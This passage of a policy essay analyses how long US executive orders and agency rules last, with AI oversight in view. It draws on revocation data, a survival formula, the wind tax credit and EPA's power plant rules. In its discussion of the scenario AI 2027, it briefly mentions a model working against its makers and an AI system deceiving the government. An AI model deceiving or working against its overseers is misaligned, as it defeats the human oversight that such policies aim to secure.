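The Mexico City policy is the standard example of such a policy. In its original form, it denied US family planning money to foreign organizations that performed or promoted abortion, even if they used other funds to do it. Reagan's administration announced it at a conference in Mexico City in 1984. George H. W. Bush, the only president since then to succeed a member of his own party, kept it. The policy has changed all six times the presidency has changed party since 1984: Bill Clinton rescinded it in 1993, George W. Bush restored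 it in 2001, Obama rescinded it in 2009, Trump restored it in 2017, Biden rescinded it in 2021, and Trump restored it again on 24 January 2025, four days into his second term.

*The Mexico City Policy* (2017), which the health research organization KFF keeps up to date, calculates that the policy has been in effect for 23 of the past 42 years. Reversals also now affect more money. The original version applied to family planning funds of roughly $300 million to $600 million a year, while Trump's 2017 version covered more than $7 billion in health aid. Rules that his administration issued in January 2026 could apply to almost $40 billion, and they add restrictions on diversity programs and "gender ideology."

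Presidents have mostly made these switches through memoranda, which a dataset of executive orders doesn't include. The numbers at the start of this section therefore largely omit the best-known case of a policy that changes with the party in power.

The data also end too early. Thrower's stop in 2013, and Lowande and Poznansky's stop in the first half of 2021 at the latest. Since then, two presidents have revoked orders at a rate that no one would have expected from either dataset.

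Biden signed 30 executive actions in his first three days, nearly half of which revoked or revised something Trump had done, according to Brooklyn Law School's *With first wave of executive actions Biden targets Trumps legacy* (2021). In roughly their first hundred days, George W. Bush revoked 5 earlier orders, Obama 9, Trump 13 and Biden 67 (Woolley and Peters, *Biden in Action*, 2021). One of Trump's 13 was his own travel ban, which he replaced with a new version.

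The jump in 2021 appears on any count, but the steady climb before it may only reflect the time window used. In their full first years, Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama 9 of Bush's, and Trump 11 of Obama's, according to *Between Two Fires*.

Trump went further in January 2025. On his first day, he revoked 78 actions in one document, including Executive Order 14110. Of these, 11 were memoranda and 67 were executive orders, or 41 percent of the 162 orders Biden had signed in four years. In March he revoked 18 more actions, six of them executive orders, through the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. By January 2026, The Washington Times (2026) counted 104 revoked orders, or 64 percent of Biden's 162. The newspaper gives the share as 62 percent and doesn't explain its method, but the count is plausible because the two lists alone contain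 73.

Some of these revocations did not reverse policy either. The January list, as published in the Federal Register, included six orders, less than three weeks old, on who takes charge of a department when its head is absent. It also included the order that set up Biden's commission on the Supreme Court, which had finished its work in 2021. Existing contracts could also keep their old terms, since a change to the purchasing rules usually applies only to new contracts, as Crowell & Moring warned government contractors in *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* (2025).

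An order's age protects it less than it used to. Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order on discrimination by federal contractors, stayed in force under every president until Trump revoked it, as Brookings' *An executive order explainer* notes. It had survived eight changes of party in the presidency, including the one that began Trump's first term. In 2024, Lowande and Poznansky cited environmental justice policy from the Clinton years as an example of executive action that had outlasted two hostile presidents. Trump has since revoked Clinton's 1994 order on the subject, in the same document that revoked Executive Order 11246.

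It is too early to say whether mass revocation is now normal or reflects an unusually bitter rivalry between Trump and Biden. A historian interviewed by The Washington Times took the second view, noting that Trump had not targeted Obama's orders as aggressively. But the next president will have even more orders to revoke. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026) counts 292 executive orders from Trump's second term up to 22 October 2026. Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year than he did* (2025) counts 220 for his whole first term.

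### A rough estimate for a ten-year plan

A ten-year plan spans two or three presidential elections, depending on when it starts. If the plan relies on an executive order, a simple formula gives a rough estimate of its chances of lasting.

The White House changed party at 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024, so the chance of a change at any one election, p, is about 0.58. If r is the chance that a president from the other party revokes an order, the order survives one election with probability 1 − pr and n elections with probability (1 − pr)^n.

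| Chance that a new party revokes the order (r) | Survives two elections | Survives three elections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15: close to the historical average for any order | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0.5: a contested order | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.64: the share of Biden's orders that Trump revoked within a year | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1: the Mexico City policy | 0.18 | 0.07 |

An order's chance of surviving depends almost entirely on r. The historical average implies that a ten-year testing program would probably survive, while the record of the Mexico City policy implies that it would probably fail. For a prominent AI order that one party associates with the other, a value between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable, which gives the order at best an even chance of lasting through two elections without interruption.

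The formula treats elections as independent, but a party that has just won the White House usually keeps it for a second term. In the same 19 elections, parties that had held the White House for only one term lost 3 times out of 10, while those that had held it for two or more lost 8 times out of 9. Suppose a president signs the plan in the party's first term and the other party is certain to revoke it if it wins. The plan's chance of surviving is 0.7 at the first election and 0.11 at the second, so its chance of surviving both is about 0.08, less than half the 0.18 in the table. The samples are tiny, and the last three elections all changed the party in power, so these figures should be treated as rough.

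A second change of party returns the founding party to power, and that party may restore the policy. If the chance that an election changes the party in the White House, p, is 0.58, the founding party has a 0.51 chance of holding the White House after two elections, but only a 0.18 chance of holding it throughout. A policy that follows its party would therefore be in force about half the time. The Mexico City policy is close to this, having been in force for 23 of 42 years.

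Whether it is enough for a policy to be in force half the time depends on what it does. An aid organization that loses its grant in one term may get it back in the next. If the government stops testing AI models before release for four years, it can later resume with new models, but it will have missed any dangerous ones released in the meantime.

The formula also assumes that an order is safe until the other party wins. However, presidents sometimes revoke orders issued under their own party, and Trump changed his mind about AI chip sales to China within months. A president can also leave an order in place and stop enforcing it. Accounting for these risks would lower the numbers in the table.

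### Where Executive Order 14110 stood

Most of the predictors in these studies pointed toward revocation for Biden's AI order.

| Predictor | Executive Order 14110 | Pointed toward |
|---|---|---|
| Control of government at signing | Split: Republicans held the House, Democrats the Senate | Survival, weakly |
| Statutory basis | Reports from developers relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 | Little protection |
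| Subject | Mostly domestic | Revocation |
| Length and publicity | 36 pages, with wide press coverage | Revocation |
| Ideological distance between the presidents | Large | Revocation |
| Party of the next president | The other party | Revocation |
| Control of Congress in January 2025 | The new president's party held both chambers | Revocation |
| Immutability of outcomes | Low: mainly reports, guidance and proposed rules | Revocation |

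Biden's 2023 AI order did cite a statute, but the statute was too old to count in *Between Two Fires*. The paper credits an order with a statutory basis only if it cites a law that Congress passed within the preceding year, on the reasoning that such an order carries out something Congress has just asked for. Congress had not recently asked for reports on AI training runs. Biden's lawyers based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, which made the requirement lawful but gave it no defenders in Congress.

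Divided government at signing was the only predictor that favored survival, and its effect changed sign when Lowande and Poznansky used different controls. A split Congress also only partly counts as divided government.

Adding the full effects of a hostile successor and a mutable outcome to the average risk of 11 percent gives the order roughly a one in five chance of revocation in the next term, even though nearly every predictor was against it. Trump revoked twice that share of Biden's orders on the first day. The studies were right about which orders are more exposed, but they badly understated how many a president would revoke in 2025.

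Of all these predictors, immutability is the one that the drafters of an order can most easily influence, but it is hard to achieve in AI oversight. Some results of Biden's order were permanent to a modest degree. NIST's guidance is public, so developers can still use it even if a later president withdraws it. But while an order can make a testing method permanently public, testing and reporting have to continue every year because the models keep changing.

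## Why expected reversal weakens a long plan before any reversal happens

Companies and foreign governments can also see the record of revocations and respond to it before a new president revokes anything. A developer that thinks an oversight order has an even chance of lasting through two elections will plan around that estimate while the order is still in force.

When a government announces a policy that it intends to keep for ten years, everyone whose help it needs guesses how long the policy will last. If they expect it to end early, they commit less to it. A developer spends less, hiring contractors instead of building a permanent testing team. A foreign government that might have held back its own AI program in return for American restraint continues the program because it doubts that the next president will keep the bargain. An engineer with offers from a federal testing center and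 a developer chooses the developer because the center may not have a budget in three years. The policy then achieves less than its designers expected, so it has weak results and few supporters when a new president looks for things to cut.

### One company's arithmetic

Suppose a government requires AI developers to test every large model for dangerous abilities, and announces that the rule will last ten years. One developer can comply either by building a laboratory for $50 million and running it for $2 million a year, or by paying contractors $15 million a year. The developer thinks the rule will either last the full ten years or end after two, when the other party might take the presidency.

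| | Cost if the rule lasts two years | Cost if it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Build a laboratory | $54 million | $70 million |
| Hire contractors | $30 million | $150 million |

If q is the chance that the rule lasts ten years, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 54 + 16q for the laboratory and 30 + 120q for the contractors. The laboratory is the better choice only if q is above about 0.23. (These sums ignore interest, which would favor the contractors, because most of the laboratory's cost comes at the start.)

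The company would therefore build the laboratory even if the rule had only a 0.5 chance of lasting. It would hire contractors instead if the chance were 0.08, the earlier estimate for an order that the other party is certain to revoke.

After two years, a new president considers whether to keep the rule. A company that built a laboratory would save $16 million over the remaining eight years if the rule ended. A company that used contractors because it expected the rule to end early would save $120 million, so it has much more reason to lobby for repeal. If every company had expected the rule to last, they would all have built laboratories, and the president would hear fewer complaints. Companies' initial expectations therefore help determine whether the rule survives.

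### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why people may doubt even a firm promise from a sincere government that never loses an election. The government's plan may be time-inconsistent, meaning that the government will later want to depart from it even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody live there, so it announces that it won't build flood defenses. But once there are houses on the plain, its best option is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. A law against building houses there would have prevented both.

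The mathematics is short. Let S measure how well society does, let π₂ be the government's policy in the second of two periods, and let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A government that could settle everything at the outset would pick π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The last term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government that chooses afresh drops the term and usually picks a different policy from the one originally planned. The two policies match only if the term is zero, either because people's early decisions don't depend on the later policy or because those decisions don't affect S.

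Kydland and Prescott argue that policy can go wrong even when each government weighs the whole future correctly, because nothing makes a later government consider how people's expectations of its choice affect earlier decisions.

Voluntary testing of AI models works the same way. Suppose officials promise developers that they will use test results only to give advice, and a test then shows that a model can shut down a power grid. The best response is then to block the release, despite the promise. Developers can foresee this, so they have a reason to volunteer less. In June 2026, weeks after Trump's order on voluntary access, an export-control directive took two of Anthropic's models offline. The directive may have had nothing to do with anything Anthropic had volunteered, but other developers could still conclude that volunteering is risky.

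Elections make the problem worse because a real government's goals can change every four years, while this theory assumes they stay fixed. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration immediately alters people's expectations, and so their decisions. This happens even if people can't predict policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how the next government will choose.

### What climate economists made of it

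Climate policy has this problem because an energy company can't recover the money it spent on a power station when the government changes the price of carbon. *Credible carbon policy* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2003) attributes the problem to these irreversible investments and to the fact that governments often pursue several goals at once and can later go back on a carbon tax or permit scheme.

*Credible commitment in carbon policy* (Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski, 2012) distinguishes three sources of doubt about a government's promise. The first is the strategic game between government and firms that Kydland and Prescott described. The second is learning, since new evidence about climate damage or the cost of cutting emissions can change which policy is right. The third is political volatility.

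Executive orders are revoked mainly because of political volatility, but what governments learn about AI may be just as important a reason for AI policy to change. A government that promised to keep the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 for ten years would be promising to ignore anything it learned about smaller models during that time. Developers could reasonably doubt that the government would keep such a promise, or that voters would want it to.

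Brunner and colleagues accept that commitment reduces flexibility, and they review three devices that might provide some of both: a law that sets a long-term framework, an independent carbon agency, and financial stakes for investors in emission markets. A framework law or an independent agency is easy to imagine for AI, but the financial stakes are harder to copy because there is no market in permits to train a model.

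### The wind tax credit

Researchers have measured this effect in American wind power. In 1992, Congress created a production tax credit that paid the owner of a new wind farm 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, for its first ten years of operation. To qualify, a wind farm had to be running before the credit expired. Investors trusted that a farm that qualified would receive all ten years of payments, and worried only about whether the credit would still be available for new farms. Because Congress, not the president, decided whether to extend the credit, the case shows how doubt about a policy's future affects investment, but is only indirect evidence about executive orders.

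Congress let the credit expire in mid-1999 and at the end of 2001 and 2003, then took six, two and nine months to renew it, according to *Using the Federal Production Tax Credit to Build a Durable Market* (Wiser, Bolinger and Barbose, 2007). A fourth lapse, at the end of 2012, lasted two days. All four renewals were retroactive, so wind farms never faced a gap in coverage, but new construction still collapsed. The figures below show new capacity in megawatts and come from two publications by the industry's trade group, the American Wind Energy Association (AWEA): the *Annual Wind Industry Report* (2009) for those up to 2004, and *The Latest Wind Energy Information* for the last pair.

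| Boom year | New capacity | Following year | New capacity | Fall | Length of lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 659 | 2000 | 67 | 90% | 6 months |
| 2001 | 1,694 | 2002 | 412 | 76% | 2 months |
| 2003 | 1,672 | 2004 | 372 | 78% | 9 months |
| 2012 | 13,131 | 2013 | 1,087 | 92% | 2 days |

The two largest falls in annual wind additions came in 2000 and 2013, although the credit was in force for almost all of both years. Congress had renewed it before 2000 began, and renewed it again on January 2, 2013. Wind farms take a year or more to develop, so developers who hesitated in 2012 had little new capacity to bring online in 2013. Between 2005 and 2008, when Congress renewed the credit before each deadline, annual additions grew from 2,420 to 8,545 megawatts.

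The damage spread to suppliers. *2013 Wind Technologies Market Report* (Wiser and Bolinger, 2014) records that wind-related jobs fell from 80,700 in 2012 to 50,500 in 2013. Wiser and colleagues had warned in 2007 that one- and two-year renewals discouraged companies from building turbine factories in the United States or paying for long-term research. They cited an analysis suggesting that the boom-and-bust cycle might have raised the capital cost of wind farms by up to 12 percent.

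Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* argues that the slumps came from doubt about whether Congress would renew the credit, and would have happened even if wind had been profitable without any subsidy. Most wind farms sold their power to utilities under long contracts, and doubt about the credit made it hard to agree on a price. Suppose that wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. If the credit is certain, the developer and the utility agree on 3 cents. If the credit has certainly gone for good, they agree on 5 cents, provided that the power is worth that much to the utility. If nobody knows whether the credit will be renewed, the developer's lenders assume it won't be and refuse to finance a contract below 5 cents. The utility won't pay more than 3 cents, because the developer would keep the difference if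 Congress renewed the credit. The utility therefore waits, even if it wants the power.

Utilities didn't sign contracts with two prices, one with the credit and one without, though such contracts should solve this problem. One utility came close in early 2005, when it asked each bidder for both prices, and the bids differed by exactly the value of the credit. An investor told Barradale that utilities did not want regulators or Congress to see what they would do without the credit.

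Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences, and about 300 of the roughly 4,000 invited answered most of the questions in May 2006. Nine in ten thought developers would still plan some new wind farms if the credit disappeared forever, and on average they guessed that a third as many projects would go ahead. New capacity in the four slump years was only 8 to 24 percent of the previous year's, but the rush to beat the deadline had inflated the previous year's total. Measured against the average of each slump year and the boom year before it, the slump years reached 18, 39, 36 and 15 percent, and two of those are above the third that respondents expected without the credit. The figures fit Barradale's account of why construction stopped, but they don't establish that doubt about the credit did more harm than abolishing it would have done.

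Part of each fall came from the rush before it. Wiser and colleagues point out that developers probably expected each renewal and waited for it, which made both the spikes and the slumps larger than they would have been if the credit had ended for good. The 2013 fall had other causes too. *U.S. Renewable Electricity* (Brown 2012), an analysis for Congress, lists weak growth in electricity demand, cheap natural gas, and state quotas for renewable power that called for only 4 to 5 gigawatts of new capacity a year from all sources. Forecasters at the time expected a steep drop even if Congress extended the credit. They predicted 10 to 12 gigawatts of new wind power in 2012, then 2 to 4 in 2013 with an extension or 1 to 2 without one. The January 2013 renewal also required developers only to show that they had started a project by the deadline, so they no longer had to hurry to finish.

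Wind farm construction can also fall when the tax credit is not in doubt. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012) attributes a dip in 2010, when wind farms could still claim the credit, to the recession and cheap natural gas.

*The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty* (Chen 2024) tries to isolate the effect of doubt by modeling when wind developers choose to build. It infers their beliefs about the credit's renewal from their timing, using the years after 2015 as a benchmark for confidence because Congress had by then set out the credit several years ahead. It estimates that developers deciding in 2011 thought the credit had only about a 30 percent chance of renewal. If they had been certain of renewal, they would have started about half as many projects that year and about a quarter more in each of the following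 seven. The total number of projects would have been roughly the same, but capacity would have been 6.3 percent higher because more wind farms would have used later, better turbines.

That is a much smaller loss than the yearly collapses suggest. Over a decade, doubt mostly shifted construction from some years to others. It still wasted a lot of money. Chen estimates the gain from removing the uncertainty at $5.9 billion and calculates that the government could have paid about 9 percent less subsidy for the same social benefit.

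Late renewals do little to revive construction. In December 2014 Congress revived the credit for a year that was almost over, and the EIA expected hardly any construction beyond what developers had already planned. Congress promised much longer support in its 2022 climate law, then cut it short in 2025.

A developer who doubts that a tax credit will last hurries to collect it, while a company that doubts that a costly AI testing rule will last has a reason to put off spending until the doubt clears. Delay could also matter more for AI than for wind farms, where it averages out over ten years of construction, because a dangerous model may come out during the wait. But companies sometimes have their own reasons to do what a policy calls for. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, kept working with the federal testing center after Trump revoked Biden's order. Expected reversal probably does the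 most harm to expensive measures that companies wouldn't otherwise take.

### What AI transition plans ask for

Four published plans differ in how much time a government would need to carry them out. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on rival states deterring one another from rushing to dominate AI. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario with two endings, in one of which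 the leading American company slows down in time.

Some actions these plans need take only weeks, so a president can order them and see the results before the next election. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and company leaders votes in late 2027 to restrict a model that appears to be working against its makers, and the president then uses the Defense Production Act to pool the computing power of several companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage, starting with cyberattacks, against a rival's project that threatens to give the rival control over everyone else.

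The institutions these plans call for take years to build. *A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators that license AI development, and later for an international system of oversight. MIRI's draft needs a record of where the world's advanced chips are, monitoring of the sites that hold them, and inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing trust. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to keep track of AI chips and the United States to make more of them at home, which requires new factories. A new president who dislikes any of this may not have to revoke it, because an unfinished inspectorate can run out of money.

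The restraints are meant to last longest. The 20-year ban in *A Narrow Path* would span five presidential elections. If the ban rested on a contested executive order, the formula used earlier would give it an 18 percent chance of surviving all five. This is one reason *A Narrow Path* calls for legislation and treaties. MIRI's halt has no fixed end and would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

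Deterrence has an advantage over a ban here. A ban requires a future president to give up something tempting because an earlier one promised to. A threat to sabotage a rival's project depends less on a predecessor's promise, since each president can see a fresh reason to stop the rival from pulling ahead. That makes the threat closer to consistent, in Kydland and Prescott's sense. But deterrence carries other dangers, including war, and the ability to carry out the threat still takes years to build and maintain.

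### If everything happens within one term

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also suggests a reason not to worry about durability. The committee's vote and a deal with China come less than a year apart, under the same president. The vice president then wins the 2028 election, so no hostile successor inherits the plan. If events go that way, who is president and who can influence the president matter far more than whether a policy could outlast an election. Someone who takes this view would spend the next two years persuading the people now in power, and would not give up speed for permanence.

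For emergency acts the objection is right. An order to halt a model for a month doesn't have to survive until 2035.

But nobody knows when the decisive period will come. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and someone who sees a 60 percent chance that the period comes before then still leaves a 40 percent chance that it comes under a president nobody can name yet. The end of the term is also a problem for the company in the example above, which needed to expect just under four years of the rule before a laboratory was worth building. Even on the first day of a term, a president can barely offer that much time without relying on a successor.

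Fast government action also depends on tools that took a long time to make. The president in *AI 2027* uses a statute from 1950, and the directive to Anthropic relied on export powers from 2018. If the government began setting up an inspectorate in December 2026 and the work took three years, it would open in December 2029, under the next president. If a crisis came sooner, officials would have to work with whatever earlier governments had left them.

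*AI 2027* avoids this problem by having very capable AI systems help design the methods for verifying the deal with China, which cuts years of work to months. That may be realistic, but it requires the government to trust the AI systems that write the safeguards just after it has caught another AI system deceiving it.

Foreign governments also look past the end of a president's term. If China gave up a lead in AI or let inspectors into its data centers, it might not be able to undo the concession when a new American president took office. The value to China of a deal signed in 2028 therefore depends mostly on what it expects the United States to do after January 2029, even if the president who signs the deal is sincere.

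The objection does count against holding back a revocable order until a more durable measure is ready. If the dangerous period might begin next year, it is better for inspectors to start work now under a weak order than in 2029 under a strong law. They will also have learned something about the job by the time a more durable measure takes effect.

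## Agency rules: slower to make and slower to undo

A president can make a policy slower to undo by having an agency write it into a rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office, but his administration took almost 22 months to repeal Biden's main limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued them as a rule under the Clean Air Act. Yet the administration dropped a Biden rule on AI chip exports in less than four months. How long a rule lasts depends mostly on the statute behind it and on when the agency finishes it.

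### How agencies make and repeal rules

An agency can regulate only where a statute authorizes it. It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register with its legal basis and reasons, and anyone can comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. The White House reviews important rules before publication, which can take another 90 days. The agency then publishes the final rule with answers to the main objections, and opponents usually sue. A court can strike down the rule if the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, skipped a step or gave inadequate reasons.

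The agency has to go through the same steps again to repeal the rule. The Supreme Court insisted on this in 1983, after the Reagan administration dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Officials argued that drivers would detach the belts, but they never explained why they couldn't require airbags instead, so the Court sent the decision back.

A 2009 ruling made repeal somewhat easier. An agency needs good reasons for a new policy, but doesn't have to prove that it is better than the old one. It must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings, or if people have relied on the old rule, for example by building a $50 million testing laboratory. An agency can therefore repeal almost any rule if it does the required work, which tends to take a year or two.

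### Shortcuts

New presidents of both parties freeze unfinished rules on or near their first day. On 20 January 2025, Trump told agencies to withdraw rules waiting for publication and to consider a 60-day delay for published rules not yet in effect.

Congress can overturn final rules under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send each final rule to Congress, which then has about 60 working days to pass a resolution against it. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough, but the president can veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Clean Power Plan for Existing Power Plants* (2016) discusses opponents' attempt to overturn Obama's 2015 power plant rule this way. Obama vetoed their resolution.

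A rule is most vulnerable to the act just after the White House changes party. If a rule reached Congress in the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets a new chance to reject it. For rules from the end of Biden's term, this look-back window opened in August 2024. Rejection bars the agency from issuing a "substantially the same" rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Congress had used the act to reject only one rule before 2017, but it rejected 16 in Trump's first term and three in 2021.

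A new administration can also stop defending a rule in court. A week before Trump left office in January 2021, EPA finalized a rule that made it harder to regulate greenhouse gases from industries with a small share of US emissions. Biden's EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the rule down for procedural defects. The court did so 82 days after EPA finalized it, according to a timeline that Harvard's environmental and energy law program keeps up to date (Harvard EELP, 2017).

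An agency's fastest alternative to formally repealing a rule is to announce that it won't enforce it. Courts seldom review such decisions, although some statutes, including the Clean Air Act, let private citizens sue violators. Agencies can also postpone compliance deadlines. When EPA did this with methane limits for oil and gas producers, D.C. Circuit judges seemed unsure that it had acted properly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

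### What an old statute can support

Two Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier to build a new policy on an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled 6–3 that EPA could not set carbon limits that assumed utilities would shift production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The majority applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of vast economic or political importance. The Court found that the Clean Air Act's general instruction to set standards did not clearly authorize a nationwide move away from coal. EPA could still regulate carbon from power plants by other means.

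Since 1984, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but courts no longer defer to the agency on how much it has.

*Loper Bright* could make some rules more durable. Under the old approach, each administration could adopt its own reading of an unclear law, and courts might accept each one. Now a ruling that a statute allows a policy should also bind the next president's agency. But if a court rules that the statute forbids the policy, that binds every later president until Congress changes the law, so supporters of a weak rule may lose both the rule and a power that a later administration would have used more carefully.

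### Eleven years of power plant rules

In December 2009, EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding formally supported limits on vehicles, but EPA relied on the same science to regulate power plants. In October 2015, it published two rules, one of which limited carbon dioxide from new plants. The other, the Clean Power Plan, required states to cut emissions from existing plants and aimed to bring the sector's emissions 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030.

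Some states and companies sued immediately. On 9 February 2016, 49 days after the Clean Power Plan took effect, the Supreme Court stayed the rule, suspending it while the case continued. No court had yet decided whether it was legal.

The stay made repeal much less urgent for Trump's first administration. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA proposed the repeal in October 2017 in response to an executive order to review the plan. The D.C. Circuit kept postponing its decision in the original lawsuit at the administration's request. Two of its judges remarked that the stay and the postponement together freed EPA from its statutory duty "for the indefinite future." The government could keep the rule from operating for years without giving reasons for repealing it.

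In June 2019, EPA finished repealing the Clean Power Plan and replaced it with the Affordable Clean Energy rule, which covered only improvements at individual coal plants. The D.C. Circuit struck down the new rule on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden's inauguration, but chose not to revive the Clean Power Plan. According to EPA (2025), the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in effect reinstated the 2019 rule.

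Biden's EPA published its own rule in May 2024. It required coal plants that meant to keep running past 2038, and new gas plants that ran most of the time, to capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The Supreme Court declined to stay the rule in October 2024. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the challengers would probably win on some points, but they didn't have to start compliance work until June 2025. The D.C. Circuit heard the case in December and had not ruled by February 2025, when the new administration asked it to hold off. The court agreed.

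| Rule for existing plants | Published | In legal effect | First limits due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Power Plan | October 2015 | December 2015 to February 2016 | 2022 |
| Affordable Clean Energy rule | July 2019 | September 2019 to January 2021, and again from 2022 to 2024 | Depended on state plans |
| Carbon Pollution Standards | May 2024 | July 2024 to November 2026 | 2030 |

One of these rules was in legal effect for about half of the eleven years after October 2015. None required an existing plant to meet a carbon limit, because each ended before its limits applied.

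The 2015 rule for new plants has done much better. The EPA proposed weakening its limits for coal in 2018, during Trump's first term, but never finalized the change, and the limits were still in force in the autumn of 2026. Industry had less reason to fight them than the other carbon limits, because hardly anyone in the United States wants to build a coal plant and the cost of complying is therefore low. EPA (2026) estimates that repealing all its remaining carbon limits for power plants would save $370 million in compliance costs over 20 years, while repealing most of the 2024 rule would save up to $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA’s Carbon Pollution Standards*, which analyzed the 2025 proposal, found that the damage to health alone would outweigh the savings.

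### The repeal that began in 2025

EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 rule. It planned to finish by that December, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*, but took nine months longer. In its June 2025 proposal, EPA argued that American power plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution, which would have removed every carbon limit on them. It also argued, more narrowly, that the technology behind the 2024 limits was not ready.

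The ambitious argument contradicted EPA's record. In 2015 the agency wrote that these plants' emissions were significant "under any reasonable threshold or definition" (quoted in Harvard EELP, 2025). EPA would have had to explain its change of position in any repeal on this ground.

EPA also changed its legal strategy. It rescinded the 2009 endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, and the following month *Why EPA may need a new strategy to repeal power plant pollution* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the agency might drop half of the June proposal. E&E News' *Power plant repeal* described a plan to repeal the 2024 limits because of doubts about the technology and to make the broader legal claim in a separate proposal.

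EPA did this on 14 September 2026. The final repeal removed the limits on existing plants and the carbon capture requirements for new gas plants. Its effective date was 16 November, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*. Twenty-one states had sued by then. They argue that EPA failed to properly consider reasonable alternatives or the harm to health and the climate, according to Associated Press' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions* (2026). A similar objection defeated the Reagan administration over airbags.

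The separate proposal could matter more in the long run. In it, EPA cites *Loper Bright* and argues that Congress never gave the agency authority under this part of the Clean Air Act to regulate power plants to protect the global climate. EPA expects to finish it in 2027. If the courts agree with that argument, a later president could not restore the limits without a new statute. If the states defeat only the September repeal, EPA could try again with better reasons.

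The fate of the endangerment finding is also undecided. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation, complained in August that after six months the court had still not scheduled the main written arguments. Environmental and health groups had sued over the repeal procedure in June, as Chemnick reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026). The finding stood for more than 16 years and survived Trump's first term, but it will stay rescinded unless a court or a later administration restores it.

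### Emissions fell anyway

By 2019, carbon dioxide emissions from American power plants were about a third below their 2005 level. As Justice Elena Kagan noted in her dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the sector had met the Clean Power Plan's 2030 target eleven years early without the plan in force. Cheap shale gas had displaced coal, wind and solar power had dropped in price, and electricity demand had barely grown. Tax credits and state quotas for renewable power had also helped. Utilities plan decades ahead, so the prospect of federal limits may have hastened some plant closures, but it was probably a minor cause.

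Coal generation rose again in 2025 as gas prices and electricity demand climbed. This reversed the trend that had made the federal rules look unnecessary, at a time when no limit on existing plants was in operation.

AI oversight may get less help from the market than this. Developers have some commercial reasons to test their models, since customers dislike products that leak data or misbehave. But a thorough test for dangerous abilities costs money and delays a release, whereas shale gas was cheaper than the coal it replaced.

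### The chip export rule

The Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which covered worldwide chip exports, on 15 January 2025. The rule exempted 18 close allies from most restrictions, limited the number of advanced chips that most other countries could buy, and kept the near-total ban for China and other countries under arms embargoes. It also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, using the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as Executive Order 14110. It was the closest the federal government had come to a finished, binding rule on frontier models.

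On 13 May, two days before the main compliance date, the department told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission later. The licensing requirement for model weights therefore ended before it applied to anyone.

The department could move so fast partly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual requirements for public comment and from most court review. This allowed officials to issue the rule without first publishing a proposal, and their successors to drop it without defending their reasons before a judge. The compliance date also made the rule easier to drop, because few companies had yet reorganized their business around it and stood to lose money if it ended, but Nvidia and several foreign governments had strong reasons to want it gone.

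The procedure for changing export controls therefore protects any single rule only a little better than an executive order would.

### What a finished rule on frontier models would have gained

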